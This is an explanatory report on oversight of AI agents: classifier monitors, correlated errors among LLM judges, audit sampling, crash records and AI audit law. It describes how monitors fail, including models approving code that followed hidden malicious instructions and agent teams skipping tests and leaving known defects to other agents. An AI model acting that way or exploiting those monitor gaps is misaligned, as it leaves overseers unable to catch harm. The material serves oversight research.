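When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session.

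At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to trigger 20 false alarms, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. A handover to a person therefore suggests either a real problem or an agent that keeps needing something the classifier wrongly refuses. But the rule counts only blocked actions, so dangerous actions that the classifier allows do not lead to a handover.

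### When bad actions are rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of good actions. Even if it catches every bad action, it will flag about 100 good ones for each bad one, so only about one alarm in 101 is real.

This is the base-rate problem. When bad actions are rare, the number of false alarms for each bad action is roughly the false alarm rate divided by the share of actions that are bad. In this example, Anthropic's first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms for each bad action, and both stages together would raise about 40. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Catching more of the bad actions hardly helps, because it can add at most one real alarm for every 100 false ones.

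If the agents took a million actions a day, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,100 alarms. Only 100 of these, about 1%, would be real. At one minute per alarm, reviewing them all would take 21 people a full working day. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of their targets when targets were equally rare. If the reviewers did as badly, they would dismiss about 30 of the real alarms.

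The monitor would still be useful because it would cut a million actions to about 10,000 and make bad ones a hundred times more common among those that people see. Anthropic's design saves most of the remaining labor by sending alarms back to the agent. A false alarm then only makes the agent retry once, so 40 false alarms for each bad action are tolerable.

### Why miss rates vary so much

The same monitor can have very different miss rates in different tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files.

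The monitors approved 54% to 93% of the actions that the answer key ruled out. Yang and colleagues then gave them the same actions again, first with the original requests and then with a sentence that stated the limits:

| Monitor | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
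| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human checker couldn't have known those rules either, so the high miss rates reflect the instructions more than the monitors. Still, a cautious checker could have blocked the action until the user clarified. Anthropic had found a related weakness in March. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

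Giving the monitors a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's monitor missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's monitor went from missing 10 of 24 to missing 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the software blocks an action when the model refuses. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

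Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 reruns with the extra sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action. Writing down an agent's limits therefore looks easy and effective, although Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, and a real user's instructions would have gaps.

A monitor may also need information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a checker that receives a short report of a command's effects in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command would also have deleted three tables. Claude Code's monitor allowed it, but the checker blocked it after receiving a report that showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This method works only for actions that can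 be tried in software first, which excludes most of what a drone does.

Outside testers found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in 2026. After the company strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on their test cases fell from 12% to 7%.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second monitor can catch some of what the first one misses, but how much depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% will. The second monitor still halves the misses, but a company that assumed independence would have five times as many as it expected.

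Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the miss rates are a and b, and r is the correlation between the two checkers' mistakes, then:

joint miss rate = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

If each monitor misses 10% of bad actions, the chance that both miss the same one is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses. A correlation of about 0.44 gives the 5% in the example. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If either monitor can block an action and each wrongly flags 1% of good actions, together they may block almost 2% of good actions.

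Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

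AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Larger panels don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was:

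9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Differences in how hard the sentences were, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only a small part of the shortfall. Human panels were worth about four to six independent votes, a rough estimate from pooled answers.

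A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often won the vote. When every model is wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that, on open-ended mathematics and programming questions, correlations between pairs of models understate the risk that all of them are wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

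Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not from monitors watching agents, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But it is a good reason to test two monitors on the same cases instead of just multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss the same problem.

### Judging familiar work

A checker can also favor work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher grades, even after adjusting for accuracy.

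The bias can be stronger when a model reviews something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate an action either as a follow-up in the same conversation or in a new one. In one setting, asking in the same conversation made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

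Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so an easy improvement may be to have a separate copy of the model review the work in a fresh conversation. This removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the two copies still share blind spots.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often check less than a single agent does, although each agent could in principle catch the others' mistakes.

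In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, and discharging everyone else would have cost about $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

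Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine, with a manager dividing the job among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

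The second task involved a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests of a model alone, or even of a team of its copies on one task, therefore don't reliably predict how such a team will behave on another task.

Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they more often failed to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and some left the problem to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to someone else. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for only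 16% on the news task, which could be chance, so something else must also contribute.

The researchers tried many ways to close the gap. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, with a single agent for comparison:

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Written safety requirements from the manager | 15 percentage points |
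| One agent working alone | 24 percentage points |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26 percentage points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 percentage points |

Reviews did not reliably help, whether they were done by fellow programmers, dedicated reviewers or the manager. Instructions to look for safety problems did not reliably help either, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The safety lead differed because it was the only agent with that job and could change any file. The written requirements did not lead to more testing, so they seem to have worked in another way, by making each programmer more cautious.

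All five models were Anthropic's, and two of the four researchers work there. The experiment also uses the single agent's choice as the correct answer, although a hospital short of money might prefer the team's. On ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead helped in a similar way, but for most models the gaps were small to begin with. The result is still a reason not to count the agents in a team as extra checkers when none of them is responsible for the whole.

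### Who checks the checker?

If an AI agent needs a monitor because it makes mistakes that nobody notices, an AI monitor seems to need one too, and so does the monitor's monitor. If so, adding more AI never produces a checker that people have reason to trust.

Critics compare AI oversight of AI to letting the police govern themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, who co-runs a company that sells AI governance tools, replies that the comparison fails if the monitor is a separate system, people set its rules, and its actions are logged and reversible. These conditions would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a separate system can still make the same mistakes as the system it monitors, and a log helps only if someone examines it.

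The chain of checkers can end with something simple enough for a person to understand completely. For example, the rule to hold the next drone whenever one stops sending data needs no AI, and an engineer could test every case. The kernel that checks Lean proofs is a larger example, though even that had a bug. Simple rules work less well for judging what a user meant. No short rule can settle whether "clean up my branches" includes deleting branches on a shared server, and most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined involved this kind of judgment.

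Using monitors from different companies probably reduces their shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to judge whether statements were true from the internal activity of 15 models. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the earlier example of two monitors with 10% miss rates, that difference would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. For a company choosing a second monitor, accuracy should probably matter more than who made it.

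Companies can also test a monitor with cases whose answers they know, as airports do with baggage screeners. A monitor can take thousands of these tests without getting tired. The choice of cases matters, as the results from Yang and colleagues show. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on examples written in advance, but a model that reviews its own work is more lenient toward what it has just produced. Such a model can do well on the test and worse in use.

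Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two statements that can't both be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions expose those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 look the same as correct answers. The test finds fewer mistakes in a model that contradicts itself less often, even if that model makes just as many.

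People can review a sample of the monitor's verdicts. This takes far less work than reviewing every action, so the chain of AIs checking AIs can end with people. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each AI judge against known correct answers for each model it judges, because its errors depend on which model it is judging.

A monitor's misses are harder to find than its false alarms. Reviewing a few hundred blocked actions would show what share of the alarms are false. But if one action in 10,000 is bad and the monitor misses 17% of the bad ones, a reviewer would have to read about 59,000 allowed actions, on average, to find one miss. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have less than a 2% chance of containing any. Reviewers could concentrate on irreversible actions and on cases where two monitors disagreed, but looking at disagreements would not reveal the mistakes that both monitors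 make.

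## Audits after the fact: samples, records and independent auditors

A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong can calculate a likely upper limit on how common problems are among the millions that nobody read.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's actions are failures. An action chosen at random is then fine with probability 1 − p, and a random sample of n actions is entirely fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the highest value that remains possible satisfies:

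(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a random sample of n actions contains no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of 300 with no failures rules out rates above 1% at that confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no failures. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

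The 30,000 checks are enough whether the agents took a million actions or a billion, so the share of actions that need checking falls as a fleet grows. But the same failure rate causes more harm in a larger fleet. If Amazon reaches its goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year, 1 failure in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a year. That might be acceptable if the failures were late parcels, but not if they were collisions.

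A few failures in the sample raise the bill quickly:

| Failures found | What 30,000 checks rule out | Checks needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rates above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | Rates above 1 in 6,300 | 47,000 |
| 2 | Rates above 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | Rates above 1 in 3,900 | 78,000 |

The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps checking until the numbers look good will make the system seem safer than it is.

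### Checking more where the stakes are high

Most actions in a purely random sample hardly matter. Suppose agents take a million actions and 0.8% of them, or 8,000, are irreversible, which is the share Anthropic estimated for its own customers' agents. A random sample of 30,000 would include only about 240 irreversible actions. If all 240 were fine, the failure rate among irreversible actions could still be as high as 1.25%, or 100 of the 8,000.

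The auditor could instead check all 8,000 irreversible actions and spend the remaining 22,000 checks on the rest:

| | Random sample | All irreversible actions first |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions checked | About 240 | 8,000 |
| Irreversible failures that a clean result could still hide | Up to 100 | None, if the auditor recognizes every failure |
| Highest plausible failure rate among other actions | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 7,300 |

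For the same 2,500 hours, the auditor learns far more about the risky actions and only slightly less about the routine ones. To estimate the overall failure rate from an uneven sample, the auditor has to weight the results. If the auditor checked 1 in 10 risky actions and 1 in 1,000 routine ones, each failure found counts as 10 if the action was risky and 1,000 if it was routine.

Because software may sort some irreversible actions into the routine group, some of the checks should stay random, even if they seem wasteful.

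### Where sampling fails

Sampling is nearly useless against rare disasters. To rule out a rate of one catastrophe per 10 million actions, an auditor would need to check 30 million actions and find no catastrophes, which would take one person about 1,250 years. Finding a catastrophe in a sample wouldn't help much either, since it would already have happened and people would probably have noticed.

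The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and failures with a common cause are not. If 30,000 actions come from 100 long sessions, and the actions within a session tend to succeed or fail together, the auditor has closer to 100 independent checks, which rule out only failure rates above 3%. A sample can also miss the conditions that cause trouble. An auditor who studied Waymo's requests for remote help on an ordinary day in November 2025 would probably have seen quick answers, and nothing like the queue that formed during the San Francisco blackout a month later.

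Software changes are a problem even when failures are fairly common, because a sample is evidence only about the version that produced it. A company that updates its agent every two weeks would need about 31 full-time reviewers to finish 30,000 checks before the next update. It could carry over some confidence from the old version if the change was small. But a software update that had presumably seemed safe enough to fly contributed to the crashes of two Amazon drones in Oregon.

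The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure in the sample. If the auditor catches only a share c of the failures in the sample, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(c × n). The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auditors who did no better would need about 220,000 clean checks, instead of 30,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They would probably do better with five minutes per action and no deadline, and planted cases could measure how much better. But c is zero for any kind of error that nobody can recognize, and no sample is large enough to limit the rate of those errors.

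### What a crash record can prove

Sampling is unnecessary for failures that are impossible to overlook. For example, a robotaxi company can calculate its crash rate by counting its crashes and dividing by the miles it has driven.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the national rate. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

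That was the best case. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take around 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars.

Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. If the cars halved the death rate, proving it would take about 1.1 billion miles, by the formula in the RAND report. A lower injury rate also takes fewer miles to prove, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Showing a rate below the human average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would take only 3.9 million miles, provided no injuries occurred in that distance.

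When the report came out, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had test-driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's best case. It accumulated those miles while carrying passengers on public roads, so the record doesn't refute the argument that test-driving couldn't show beforehand whether the cars were safe. Waymo had to rely on other evidence, such as simulations and engineering reviews, when it decided to start the service.

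The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is plausible if the true average is anywhere from about 1 to 9, but even 9 is far below 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets.

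Most of the doubts about the comparison are too small to reverse its result. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The company also counts crashed vehicles for both sides. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should. The underlying crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

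The benchmark is not very demanding, however, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and Waymo's cities get little or no snow.

Waymo has still driven too few miles for its record to prove anything about deaths alone, so it does not publish a separate rate for them. At the national rate RAND used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance is just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher than the national rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The right benchmark for city streets may also differ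 from the national rate, which includes freeways and motorcycles.

Waymo pools all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. This makes the record weak evidence about the latest version. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human benchmark, which might take a few weeks because Waymo drives millions of miles a week. It would have to drive about 270 million miles without such a crash to show that it is as good as Waymo's own average. That is as many miles as the company has driven in its history.

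The record includes only crashes, so it leaves out some harm. It includes a collision in which another car hits a stopped Waymo, but not the 40-minute delay that Waymo's cars caused an ambulance during the blackout. A crash rate is good evidence about crashes, but a city that also cares about blocked fire engines has to count those separately.

AI agents have no comparable record. No agency collects a report every time an agent deletes the wrong file, and nobody knows how often people make that mistake in the same amount of work.

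### What a usable record contains

To help an auditor find out why something went wrong, a log should record the time of each action, the software version, the information the system had, what it did, which alerts came up, and how any person responded. The public accounts of the Tolleson drone crashes lack information about alerts and human responses.

The company that keeps the log may have a reason to change it. Engineers can make changes detectable by chaining the entries together. A standard formula turns each entry into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recalculate every later one to hide the change. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider every evening, it can't rewrite earlier entries without the outsider noticing.

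A chained log shows that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything. An AI agent that can write to its own log could leave something out, so a separate program should do the recording. A second source also helps. Waymo, for example, requests police reports to decide which of its crashes caused serious injuries.

Near misses belong in the record because they are more common than accidents. An auditor needs about 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%, according to the formula in the RAND report. Waymo's record has about 180 injury crashes, which is enough, but only about 3 serious ones. If the company also counted every time a car braked hard to avoid a pedestrian, it could find out much sooner whether a new release had made its cars less safe. This works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. For example, a drone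 operator that counted close passes with cables would learn about the risk of hitting a cable but not about the risk of battery failure.

Many near misses are known only to the person involved, who may not want to report them. American aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that someone reports promptly. The reports are valuable for what they describe, but their number is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when people become more willing to report.

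Software can automatically log some near misses, such as every flight in which a drone passes within three meters of an obstacle it detects.

Auditors also need access to the complete log so they can draw a random sample themselves. If the company chooses which records to hand over, it can leave out the ones that show problems, and the rule of three no longer applies because the sample isn't random.

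### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor who has good records can still misreport what they show. The best evidence on when auditors do this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). It reports a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, in western India, run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although it could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently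 not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

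Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and other airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. For 73% of the plants, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

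Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. It was incomplete, because auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

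The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee but no risk of a repeat measurement could simply keep the extra money, and a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one. The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, which gave owners good reason to fear an honest report, so truthful audits might achieve less where nobody acts on them.

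The repeat measurements also show that sampling can change behavior as well as estimate a failure rate. If an engineer has a 20% chance of repeating each reading, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. That threat can influence the auditor even if the sample is too small to measure anything rare. Although it has no such effect on a drone, it can influence the company that writes the drone's maintenance records.

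### The FAA and the 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own employees may do the checking. The FAA does not have enough specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorize company staff to make some of the findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers represented the FAA while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

The FAA delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX in this way, including work on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

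The US House Transportation Committee investigated and concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, that the delegation created conflicts of interest, and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, and many FAA engineers did not know this. Independent auditors with the same incomplete description could have missed the danger too. Delegation also has an advantage, because Boeing's engineers understand Boeing's aircraft better than almost anyone else. The Gujarat researchers could assign auditors at random because any trained team can measure soot. Far fewer people can assess a flight control system, and most of them work for manufacturers, used to, or hope to. The FAA's proposed drone rule has the same tension between expertise and independence, because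 manufacturers would declare that their own designs comply.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

Qualified people are just as scarce in AI, where lawmakers have only begun to require outside audits. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law mostly follows earlier ones in California and New York but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

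The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Once a year, an outside auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

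The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the company generally has to describe and justify them.

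The act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But compared with the reforms in Gujarat, these are modest protections:

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer |
| Second check of the auditor's findings | Repeat measurement of 20% | Not required |
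| Extra pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not required |

An Illinois auditor who wants the job again next year therefore has some reason to be lenient, as auditors did under Gujarat's old system. Even that system limited how many years in a row a company could use the same firm, but the Illinois audit provisions set no limit. But the lead auditor has to sign the report, which must list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. A well-known firm that signed a false report could damage its reputation if someone found out.

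Companies that break the Illinois law face modest penalties, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that the audits cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties.

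A larger limitation is that companies write the frameworks themselves, whereas in Gujarat the law set the pollution limits. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the risk that a model will get around oversight, but mostly leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A company with a vague framework could pass its audit more easily than one that made demanding promises and broke a few.

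The act also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but most of the listed incidents have already caused death or injury. One exception is close to a near-miss report. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public will also be able to file reports, an option the crane operator in Tolleson apparently didn't have.

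The federal government has a faster but weaker arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal teams that monitor the safety of their models and to hire external auditors to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. The White House is considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

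The standards for internal controls are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the companies will have to hire their auditors before they have agreed on the standards. That may be reasonable if the auditors help set up the controls, but they would then be poorly placed to judge those controls.

### Auditing the actions themselves

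Neither the Illinois law nor the accord, as the news reports describe it, requires an auditor to examine individual actions. An Illinois auditor could sign a favorable report on a company with a sound framework, qualified managers and a working process for reporting incidents, even if the company's agents deleted thousands of customers' files that year. The report would be correct, because the act does not count lost files as a catastrophic risk.

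This division of labor makes some sense. Financial auditors don't check every payment either. They test whether the company's own checks work, then look at a sample of transactions to see whether those checks caught what they should have.

Auditors of AI agents could do the same with a manageable amount of work. If a company reviewed 30,000 of its agents' actions a year, an outside auditor could repeat a random 20% of those reviews, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the pollution readings. At five minutes each, those 6,000 checks would take 500 hours. They would show how often the company's reviewers miss failures that an outsider can see, though they would add little evidence about how often the agents fail.

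The Illinois law allows this, because the auditor has to assess internal controls and can see any material reasonably needed to do so. If a company's framework promises regular reviews of its agents' actions, the auditor has a reason to test whether the reviews happen and whether they work. But the auditor may never look at any actions if the framework doesn't mention such reviews.

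## When human oversight counts, and who answers when it fails

To test a company's human reviewers, an auditor needs a standard. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to reduce it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Their answer has four parts:

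- causal power: the overseer can do something that makes a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to tell when a risk is close and which action would reduce it
- self-control: the overseer can choose that action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests

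An overseer gets no causal power from a stop button that doesn't work, or from a procedure in which colleagues routinely ignore the overseer's reports. Self-control depends on the task as well as on willpower. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer lacks it if watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

Here is how two of the overseers from earlier sections compare:

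| | Flight coordinator with many drones | Developer approving an agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can land a drone or hold one on the ground, if the company gives the authority | Can refuse any command before it runs |
| Epistemic access | Can see that a drone has stopped sending data, but not a crane that is missing from the plan | Can read the command, but may not know what it will do |
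| Self-control | Doubtful late in a 14-hour shift | Weakens after dozens of requests |
| Fitting intentions | Wants safe flights, but may also face pressure to keep parcels moving | Wants a safe result, but also wants the task finished |

In Tolleson, a coordinator probably had no sign of danger before the first collision but had about seven minutes to prevent the second. The same person could therefore have been useless against the first collision and effective against the second, so it makes little sense to call a job "effective oversight" without naming the risk.

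The developer has more power and better information, yet the testers in Anthropic's August experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. They probably fell short on attention and motive. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in hiring, where a manager has to pick the strongest candidates and also correct the software's unfairness. They add that making overseers answer for their decisions can backfire, since someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

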